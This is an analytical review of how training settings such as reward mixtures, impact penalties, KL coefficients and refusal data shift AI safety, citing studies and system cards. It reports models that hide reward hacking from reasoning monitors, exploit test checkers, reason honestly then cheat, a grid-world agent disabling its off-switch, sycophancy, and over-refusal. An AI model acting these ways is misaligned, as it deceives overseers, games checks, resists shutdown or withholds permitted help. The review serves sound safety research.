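In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated and A/B tests, and release some updates to volunteers first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

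All of these promises concern testing and communication, and none commits OpenAI to removing the thumbs signal, limiting its weight, or publishing changes to the mixture. The post-mortem doesn't give the weights from before or after the update, or explain what the primary signal measured, how OpenAI turned thumbs into a score, or how it normalised the signals. It also doesn't state whether OpenAI lowered the primary weight. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how far the balance moved, or check whether a later update moved it again.

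The missing details also make it hard to confirm the diagnosis. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company trained a separate model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against". Over-optimisation happens when training finds answers that score well on an imperfect measure but aren't good. It can grow worse as training continues, even if every weight stays the same. The public account is consistent with dilution, over-optimisation or both. Dilution calls for rebalancing the weights, while over-optimisation might call for a shorter training run or a better model of user approval.

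Lambert also reports that many respected people in the field thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT more flattering on purpose and reversed course only after the backlash. He disagrees, and attributes the update to a training and evaluation error. People who shape model behaviour at several laboratories had told him they were not concerned with user retention. The post-mortem gives his view some support, since the company describes a signal that looked useful and a missing test. But a team can train a model to please people without intending to, because an approval signal rewards whatever users click on.

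### Penalties for side effects

Developers choose what a reward mixture scores, but a robot can also do damage that nobody thought to score. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a general penalty for such side effects, called attainable utility preservation. The idea is that a harmful side effect usually changes what else the robot could achieve. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves the vase.

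Before each action, the robot estimates how well it could pursue a set of other goals after taking that action, and how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could collect for goal i after taking action a in situation s. The formula counts gains as well as losses, because a robot that avoids being switched off gains the ability to pursue almost any goal. The robot's new reward for an action is then:

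R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ after doing nothing, and λ is the penalty weight. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. The other goals could be random, and five were enough.

Dividing by the scale makes λ easier to interpret. In these grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the robot could achieve nothing else afterwards. The penalty then equalled the scale, which made the reward for finishing 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the robot never reached the goal. These values hold only for a goal worth 1, because λ has to grow in proportion to the reward, as a Lagrange multiplier does.

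Very small values of λ brought side effects back. In one world the robot pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Turner and colleagues concluded that designers can "seemingly decrease λ until effective behavior is achieved", which lowers the risk of releasing a robot that is too reckless. A developer who follows this advice loosens a safety setting step by step while watching performance. This is a reasonable way to find a workable value, and far safer than starting loose and tightening after accidents, but it works only if useful behaviour appears before dangerous behaviour.

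One of the grid worlds does not meet that condition. The robot there will soon be switched off, and it can reach its goal only by disabling the off-switch. The right behaviour is to leave the switch alone and fail the task. A team that lowered λ until the robot succeeded would therefore have lowered it until the robot disabled the switch. At the default setting, a version of the robot that planned nine steps ahead left the switch alone. A version that compared only the immediate effects of its actions left it alone only when λ was above 1, and in that range it never reached the goal in any of the worlds.

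*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) works out when gradual loosening is safe. For example, a robot might choose between doing nothing, a reasonable plan worth 0.6 with an impact of 3, and a catastrophic plan worth 0.9 with an impact of 6. It picks the option with the highest value after subtracting the impact multiplied by a penalty weight, λ. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once λ falls below 0.2, and the catastrophic plan beats the reasonable one once λ falls below 0.1.

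Between those values the robot is useful and safe. A team that starts at 0.24 and lowers λ in 10% steps will land in this range and can stop there. A team that cuts λ to a quarter each time will go from 0.24 to 0.06, and its robot's first action will be to cause the catastrophe. The safe range is wider if catastrophes have much more impact than reasonable plans. TurnTrout calculates that if every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in value by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, then λ can fall to a third of the value that permits a reasonable plan before any catastrophe becomes possible.

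The starting value also has to be safe. In an exercise by TurnTrout, a team has proved that there is a wide gap between useful and catastrophic settings, and plans to launch a capable AI at a setting of 1. The team lead refuses to delay the launch without a specific reason. The reason is that nobody has shown that 1 is on the safe side of the gap. TurnTrout suggests starting with a penalty so strict that it permits about as much impact as making one paperclip.

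The procedure finds a useful plan before it reaches a catastrophic one, given a safe start, small steps and a wide gap. This assumes that the penalty measures impact correctly, which the procedure doesn't test. It also offers no protection if the team finds the first useful plan disappointing and keeps lowering λ, because a robot with a weak enough penalty behaves like one with no penalty.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that the original method gives no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety. In their version, the developer sets an acceptable rate of violations, and the method adjusts λ to meet it while the system is in use. The update rule is almost the same as for a Lagrange multiplier, with the target rate in place of the cost limit and a cost of 1 for each harmful action and 0 for each safe one.

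With a target of 5% and a learning rate of 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that if a high enough λ makes the system safe, the long-run violation rate will not exceed the target, even when an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on software repair and games that track ethical violations, the measured rates came close to the targets.

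Choosing λ by its effect on violations is clearly better than choosing it by usefulness, but the guarantee covers only detected violations. The rule treats an undetected harmful action as safe and lowers λ. If a system's violations became harder to detect, its penalty would therefore weaken while its recorded violation rate stayed on target.

### Google's misapplied penalty

A training run at Google shows how violations can become harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before giving an answer. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might rig the test that checks the repair.

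Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

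These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, so they don't measure how often the model cheated overall. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the telltale features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

The arithmetic of a reward mixture shows why this can happen. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.5 on average, and the penalty subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Open cheating then earns 0.2, less than honest work, so the penalty seems to work. But cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning still earns 1. Raising the penalty from 0.8 to 8 lowers the reward for open cheating to -7 and leaves the reward for silent cheating unchanged. A stricter setting would therefore add to the pressure to hide cheating, while making the penalty score look even better.

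Google has some evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. In a comparable run, developers removed the reasoning from the penalty's input, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The evidence that the penalty increased cheating is weaker, because models can learn more shortcuts during training for other reasons. The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any product.

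A model's silence about its cheating matters because developers rely on written reasoning to catch it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* argued that having people check a model's behaviour by hand was unlikely to scale, and that reading its reasoning was a promising alternative. It described an advanced model whose reasoning revealed reward hacking while it was fixing a code repository. Google cites the misapplied penalty as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google could tell that the cheating had continued because it also examined the solutions, where it could measure shortcuts whether or not the model mentioned them.

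## KL coefficients and how far training may move a model

Training from human feedback usually penalises a model for moving away from a reference model. The KL coefficient, β, sets how much reward the model loses for each unit of distance, so a lower β lets training move it further. Unlike a penalty for harm, this penalty doesn't require measuring harm, because it applies to any change in the model's behaviour, good or bad. Whether lowering β loosens a safety limit depends on how safe the reference model was and on what the reward favours.

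### What distance costs

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, it is a sum over all possible answers y:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the new model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The sum, measured in nats, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the new model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the new model always gives one answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, the sum is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

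The KL penalty discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but it doesn't rule any out, because language models give every possible text at least a tiny probability. If the reference model gave an answer zero probability, the penalty would be infinite and would amount to a ban.

Training then maximises the average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r(y) is the reward. The best policy has an exact form:

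π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one good and one bad. The reference model gives the bad one 1% of the time, but a flawed reward model scores it 1 point higher.

| β | Probability of the bad answer after training | Distance from the reference model |
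|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.08 nats |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 nats |

Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore turns a rare fault into nearly certain behaviour. Only the ratio of the reward advantage to β matters, so at a β of 0.001, which is common in recent training, an advantage of 0.01 would be enough to take the bad answer from 1% to 99.6%. The formula describes where training ends up if it runs long enough. Real runs stop earlier, so when β is very small, much of the limit on how far the model moves comes from the number of training steps and the learning rate.

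As with cost limits, a reader needs the formula to know whether a higher value is stricter. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes the KL coefficient as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

### Over-optimisation

Developers adopted the penalty mainly to keep the reward model's scores reliable. A reward model learns from answers that an early version of the language model wrote. As training changes the language model, its answers look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. The result is over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. Lambert suspected this had happened in the GPT-4o update. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces the problem to how training compresses complex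 human values into a much simpler signal, often a single score.

Early KL coefficients varied widely. OpenAI used 0.05 in its 2020 work on summarising text and 0.02 in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic used 0.001 for an assistant it described the same year, and said a penalty that small might not be needed at all. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each reward model had its own scale.

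Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of the KL penalty. They used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. When they trained a language model against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance from the reference model, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. In their experiments the penalty worked much like stopping training early, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to other settings. On this evidence, β controls how far a model moves from the reference model but does little to improve its quality at a given distance.

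Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of setup to compare coefficients in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. For Pythia 1B, which has about a billion parameters, the gold score collapsed at 0.001, even under a new method they had designed to discount unreliable rewards. The best value for standard training was 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for the slightly larger Qwen2.5 1.5B, so a team that copied β from one model to the other could be wrong by a factor of ten.

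Even the best coefficient left a lot of over-optimisation. With β at 0.01, Pythia 1B's summaries at one point beat human-written ones 55.8% of the time, as scored by the gold model. By the end of training they won only 21.0% of the time, although the proxy score had kept rising. One of the final summaries was a string of fragments separated by slashes. The proxy's accuracy at ranking the model's answers had dropped toward 50%, the level expected by chance.

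Raising β further kept the model closer to the reference but left it less room to find better answers. The new method did better at the same β, with a final win rate of 60.0%. It gives less weight to answers for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the update. In the terms used earlier, the method improves the safeguard rather than moving along the existing curve, as a change in β does.

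Ono and colleagues could choose β well because they could check results against the gold model. A company has human raters for a small sample of answers and only the proxy for the rest. If it tried a range of β values and compared final proxy scores, the smallest values would probably look best, because a weaker penalty gives the model more freedom to raise that score.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the term

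In 2025 many developers turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer to a mathematics problem is correct or its code passes a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. GRPO became the usual algorithm for this training. DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, used a KL coefficient of 0.04 in its 2024 paper on mathematics and 0.001 for its R1 reasoning model a year later.

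*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. It argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, and that penalizing distance hinders this. Mistral dropped the penalty from its Magistral models, reporting that they moved far from the reference model even with the penalty and that keeping a copy of the reference in memory was not worth the computing resources. The Allen Institute for AI left it out of Olmo 3. Others argued that the original reason for the penalty no longer applies, because a program that checks arithmetic stays accurate however much the model changes.

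That last argument holds for over-optimisation of a learned reward model, but it doesn't cover the model's other habits. A reward for correct arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the model still declines to explain how to make a poison, and the KL penalty was the only part of the objective that discouraged changes to such habits. Its effect was weak, though, because training usually computes the penalty only on prompts in the training set, and a set of mathematics problems contains no requests for instructions on making poison.

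The measured benefit of removing the KL penalty is small. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 41.48% before training, 53.37% after training with β at 0.001, and 53.97% after training with no penalty. With their own reward, which also favours concise answers that draw closely on the question, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 54.13% to 53.31%. They call the gaps relatively small.

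They measured only accuracy and answer length in this comparison, so it is no evidence that removing the penalty was safe. It also compares almost no penalty with none. A team that had only these figures would slightly favor removing the penalty when rewarding correctness alone and keeping it when using the new reward, in both cases for reasons unrelated to safety.

Some teams have kept the KL penalty. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek described varying the penalty's strength by domain, and found that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none. Researchers who train against learned reward models, such as Ono and colleagues, still use coefficients of 0.005 or more.

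### Safety before and after reasoning training

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that reasoning training can leave safety intact. The researchers used five sets of harmful prompts to test models before and after training. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across six models trained with verifiable rewards, but rose by about 25 points across two models trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to copy written examples of reasoning.

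The average hides some increases in harmful answers. On the largest of the five sets, with 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful answers rose in four of the six models trained with verifiable rewards. The other two started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics that had answered 62.6% of the prompts harmfully, so they had a lot of room to improve. Their shares fell to 52.6% and 38.0%. In the three models that started from versions already trained as assistants, the share rose by 0.6, 2.8 and 5.8 percentage points. The largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, went from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is still far below the 27.5% and 50.3% reached by the supervised models built on the same base.

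Cho and colleagues also use the exponential formula above to show that the change in safety depends on the covariance between an answer's safety and the factor by which training multiplies its probability. If successful answers are no more or less safe than unsuccessful ones, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same at any positive β. Safety is preserved in this case because reward is unrelated to harm, and the penalty contributes nothing.

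If there is a connection, they prove an upper bound on the change in safety, but it can be too loose to help. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in half its attempts and β is so small that training removes nearly all the failures. The bound then allows safety to change by up to 100 percentage points, a limit that any change would satisfy.

The researchers used KL coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 in their own training runs but did not compare different values, so the results can't show whether the KL penalty made a difference.

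*ThinkSafe* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that training a model to reason can make it less safe. The two positions are compatible because "reasoning training" covers both methods that Cho and colleagues tested, and one of them, supervised fine-tuning, clearly reduced safety.

Verifiable rewards can also fail when a model learns to cheat the checker. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute gave four models hard programming problems in an environment with three deliberate flaws. One flaw let a program exit with a success code before any test had run. The researchers described the flaws in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to cheat under most of the β values tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02).

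The penalty probably did so little because it was small compared with the reward. If the reference model cheated once in a million attempts, a model that always cheats is about 13.8 nats away from it. At a β of 0.02, the penalty for that distance is 0.28, while passing the tests earned a reward of 4. β would have to be about 0.29 for the penalty to cancel that reward, and a penalty that strong would also make it harder to learn honest solutions.

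The penalty changed how the models cheated. With β at 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway. This is probably because the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so a written plan to cheat adds to the distance from it, while ordinary reasoning adds little. If so, a KL penalty can have a side effect like that of Google's misapplied penalty, even though nobody aimed it at the reasoning.

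Golechha and colleagues also tested for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by framing a colleague. They saw more of it without the KL penalty, though not consistently. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 4.0% on their overall measure with no penalty and 4.3% with the coefficient at 0.02. A developer who kept the penalty might therefore get a model that misbehaves somewhat less elsewhere but is harder to catch cheating.

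### Whether the penalty is a safety limit at all

A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does. A high β therefore protects the refusals of a carefully tested assistant, but it also protects harmful answers if the reference model gives them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* explains in terms of reward that, with any penalty above zero, making bad outputs rarer in a fully trained model lowers its total score.

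*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the KL term can stall safety training. In GRPO, the reward provides no training signal when all the answers in a group score equally, including when every answer is unsafe. If a model answers a prompt safely only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no safe one. Only the secondary terms then act on the model. The KL term holds it near its unsafe starting point, and the variety bonus included in many recipes spreads its answers over more kinds of unsafe response.

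Their remedy applies the KL penalty selectively, using a coefficient of 1 on harmless prompts to keep the model close to its behaviour before safety training. The model also learns from examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. The aim is to prevent over-refusal, which ordinary GRPO can cause. In one 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO cut harmful answers on a standard test from 52.3% to 18.8%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to 25.6%.

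In a test on Qwen3-8B, adding the penalty on harmless prompts to the rest of the method lowered over-refusal from 6.60% to 1.20%, which is good evidence that the penalty protects helpfulness. The reported safety error also fell, from 2.25% to 1.88%, but this figure averages four tests, including the over-refusal test, so it is unclear whether harmful answers became rarer. In this design, lowering β would make the model refuse more, so a reviewer who assumed that a lower β always means looser safety would misread the change.

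A KL penalty can also protect good behaviour during other training if developers apply it to the right prompts. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to teach a model something narrow without changing its behaviour elsewhere. In one experiment they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on other subjects too. To prevent this, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing the examples into the training data did not help, and giving them more weight helped only by worsening performance on the medical task. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty computed on those examples and a method that learns from pairs of good and bad answers.

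In a second experiment, a small model was trained to find greatest common divisors with users who always proposed correct answers. It became better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. A KL penalty was again promising, though another method did better and the results varied a lot between runs. The choice of examples mattered greatly, because only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to those problems.

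Both experiments still showed a trade-off between learning the task and keeping good behaviour. They also suggest that a KL penalty mainly protects behaviour on the kinds of prompt the developer uses to compute it. Reporting the coefficient without describing those prompts leaves out much of what the penalty limits.

Developers can also limit how far a model moves by choosing a training target close to its existing behavior. *ThinkSafe* has the model answer harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse, then trains it on the answers that pass a safety filter. The paper proves that, of all the targets the filter would accept, the model's own answers with the unsafe ones removed are the closest to the original model in KL divergence, so the model can become safer while moving as little as possible. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, this method lowered Qwen3-8B's average safety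 error from 19.57% to 4.50%.

### Limits in theory

Even with a good reference model, a small KL distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are exponentially rare, a weaker penalty still lets true quality improve under some further assumptions. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common than that, a model can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the reference model and being no better than it.

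Suppose that one in a billion of the reference model's answers is nonsense that the reward model scores at 1,000. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats from the reference model, but its average reward is 10 points higher. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, which may be part of why KL penalties have worked in practice, but they warned that future sources of reward might not be light-tailed.

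This result doesn't apply to a checker that gives a reward of only 1 or 0, because it can't make an error of 1,000. But if β is small enough, the KL penalty can still be too weak to prevent exploits. Suppose the reference model used an exploit once in a billion attempts. A model that always uses it has a KL divergence of about 20.7 nats from the reference model. At a β of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.02, while the exploit gets a reward of 1.

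Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, question whether staying close to the reference model prevents bad actions. Many reference models are imitators, trained to predict what people would write or do. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a good imitator's predictions are uncertain, so it gives some probability to many actions, including some that no trustworthy person would take. An agent in training can exploit this by moving into unfamiliar situations, where bad actions add little to the KL divergence. Their proof concerns idealised predictors and very capable agents, so it is little evidence of how often present models do this. They propose a reference model that becomes more restrictive when its predictions are uncertain.

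### When the same β sets a different limit

A training program can't add up the KL divergence over every possible answer, so it estimates the sum from the answers it samples. The choice of estimate changes what β does. One common approach subtracts ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled answer, and training then heads for the exponential formula. GRPO originally used a different estimate and put it directly into the quantity that training minimises:

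π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − ln(π_ref(y)/π(y))

Both estimates give the right distance on average. But training follows the slope of the estimate, and the average slope of GRPO's version is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This divergence mainly penalises a model for dropping the reference model's answers, and less for adopting new ones. In the two-answer example, if each answer is a single word and nothing else in GRPO changes the rewards, the two estimates lead to quite different outcomes.

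| β | Bad answer, penalty subtracted from the reward | Bad answer, GRPO's original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

At a β of 0.5, switching training software could turn a rare fault into one that occurs about half the time, even if β stayed the same. Neither version is always stricter, as the last row shows. DeepSeek's V3.2 report describes a corrected KL estimate for GRPO, partly because the original could produce extremely large updates when the new model had almost stopped using a word that the reference model favoured.

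GRPO's normalisation also changes how much effect β has. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it makes them ten times larger, so β has a tenth of the effect it would otherwise have.

Developers can also change the reference model during training. While training R1, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the measured distance to zero, so the model can move further from the original at the same β. In the two-answer example with β at 0.5, training raises the bad answer's probability from 1% to 7%. If the developers then make that model the new reference and train again, the probability rises to 36%, and a third round done the same way raises it to 80%. Three full rounds at 0.5 have the same effect as one at 0.17. The configuration file would show 0.5 throughout, so a reviewer would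 have to measure the distance from the original model to see how far training had moved it.

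## Refusal training and the measurement of over-refusal

A language model learns when to refuse from examples and rewards, so developers adjust how readily it refuses through several settings: the share of harmful prompts in the training data, the number of harmless prompts that look harmful, the reward for refusing, and any penalty for refusing needlessly. These settings shape the model's own refusals, though a separate classifier may still block an answer later.

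### How training sets the readiness to refuse

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, varied the share of harmful prompts in training. Their method, TARS, teaches a model to reason about a request before answering. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model briefly on examples of such reasoning, then used GRPO with a safety reward on harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward on harmless ones. Each run used 2,000 prompts, with between 10% and 90% of them harmful. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model more resistant to attacks but also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

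The data mixture is therefore a safety setting, though it is rarely listed as one. If a team with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts adds another 1,000 harmless ones to improve the model's writing, the share of harmful prompts falls from 50% to 33%.

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse harmless requests too. The reward quickly rose almost to its maximum, and the responses became short. A stock refusal earns the full safety reward on every harmful prompt, so the reward did not teach the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

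Borderline examples, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, can teach a model to tell the two apart. Adding them to TARS reduced refusals while safety held steady. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts with carefully reasoned responses. The models refused too much, so the researchers added up to 915 harmless variants of the same prompts. Across two models, the share of borderline prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, which means that unsafe responses to harmful prompts increased by more than half. One likely reason safety fell in STAR-1 but not in TARS is that the additions cut the harmful share of the STAR-1 data from 100% to about 52%, whereas the TARS comparison kept that share fixed.

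Developers can also change the reward itself. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, trained models to list possible harms before responding. Their basic reward is 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation classifier gives the response in any category of harm. A second version adds a penalty for needless refusals:

reward = 1 − risk(y) − 0.3 · [y is a refusal and the prompt is judged safe]

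The square bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach, and a safety judge rates the question as safe. With invented risk scores, the rewards might be:

| Response | Risk score | Basic reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Useful answer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Vague answer that avoids the question | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

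Under the basic reward, a refusal scores higher than a useful answer because the useful answer mentions chemicals. The penalty reverses that order. When a prompt is judged safe, an answer can have up to 0.3 more measured risk than a refusal before it scores lower. If the judge wrongly labels a dangerous prompt safe, the dangerous answer gets the same allowance. The vague answer still scores highest because neither version of the reward measures helpfulness. As with any GRPO reward, the penalty has no effect when it applies equally to every response in a group.

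The penalty had a small effect. On XSTest, false refusals fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, and correct refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 92.7% to 92.0%. On another test, the model produced no harmful answers in 300 attempts, with or without the penalty, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 1%.

### What an over-refusal test counts

XSTest contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts with suspicious wording, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. By 2024 the test had become too easy for some models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all of the XSTest prompts, but it refused 37.7% of the hardest prompts in their own, much larger test.

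The prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, were generated automatically. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five versions meant to be harmless that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each version was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. OR-Bench also includes 600 harmful prompts to test whether a model simply answers everything.

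The voting models wrongly passed 16% of the prompts that experts had labeled harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. The share could be higher in the hard set, because models are more likely to refuse prompts that really are harmful. A model that refused nothing in the hard set might therefore be answering some harmful prompts.

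The choice of prompts affects the measured rate at least as much as these errors do. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected prompts close to the point where models switch from answering to refusing, and found that models refused them much more often than prompts from an OR-Bench-style pool. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new test prompts. Its over-refusal scores agreed well with OR-Bench's but had a weak negative correlation with XSTest's, so a developer could report progress on XSTest even if users saw none.

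Testers must also decide what counts as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of standard refusals and counts a refusal when the similarity exceeds 0.6. Raising that threshold would lower the reported refusal rate without changing the model. Cui and colleagues searched for keywords in responses to the full set and used GPT-4 to judge responses to the hard one. The two methods differed by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points on the models they checked, which is small unless a developer is claiming an improvement of about that size.

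### Two tests of the same boundary

A harm test usually counts a refusal as a success, while an over-refusal test counts it as a failure, so a model can get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything or on the second by answering everything. In the InvThink experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model that had supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone refused every harmful prompt in XSTest and 98% of the harmless ones.

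Teams that each work on one test can therefore undo each other's changes. Suppose the model can't distinguish a locksmith's question from a burglar's. The safety team can improve its score by making the model refuse both questions, and the product team can improve its own by making the model answer both. Neither change makes the model better at telling the two people apart.

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models in 2024 and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *SSP-Bench* still found a correlation of 0.836 in September 2026. For example, the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline prompts.

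These correlations describe the models developers have built so far. They don't prove that a given gain in safety always brings the same increase in over-refusal, and another experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that the increase varies between models. When they added an instruction to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5-turbo refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral-large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones.

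### When fewer refusals mean loosening

GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate on the hard but harmless OR-Bench prompts fell from 57.4% to 38.4% to 12.7% over three releases in 2023 and 2024. The later releases also answered more of the harmful prompts, and the last one refused only 62% of them. A version of GPT-4 from the same period refused 12.1% of the harmless prompts but was much safer. The over-refusal rate alone therefore could not show whether a model had become more permissive or better at recognising danger.

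As with the update to Fable 5's classifiers, readers also need the miss rate from before and after the change, measured on the same harmful prompts and by the same standard. If misses rise as false refusals fall, the developer has loosened the model. The harmful prompts should include borderline requests, since a model can become more permissive on those while still refusing every explicit request for help building a bomb. A falling refusal rate is a reason to ask for the miss rate, but it isn't evidence of loosening by itself.

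Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include both the over-refusal rate and the share of harmful requests that receive a harmless response. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, over-refusal fell from 0.71% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.06% for Mythos Preview. The share of harmful requests that received a harmless response also fell, from 99.27% to 97.84%, which means failures roughly tripled, from 0.73% to 2.16%.

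By the test above, Mythos Preview was looser overall than Opus 4.6, but nearly all the extra failures concerned illegal and controlled substances. On that subject, Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time, while Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time. This looks more like a gap in one subject than a general shift toward answering, and a developer could fix it without making the model refuse more elsewhere.

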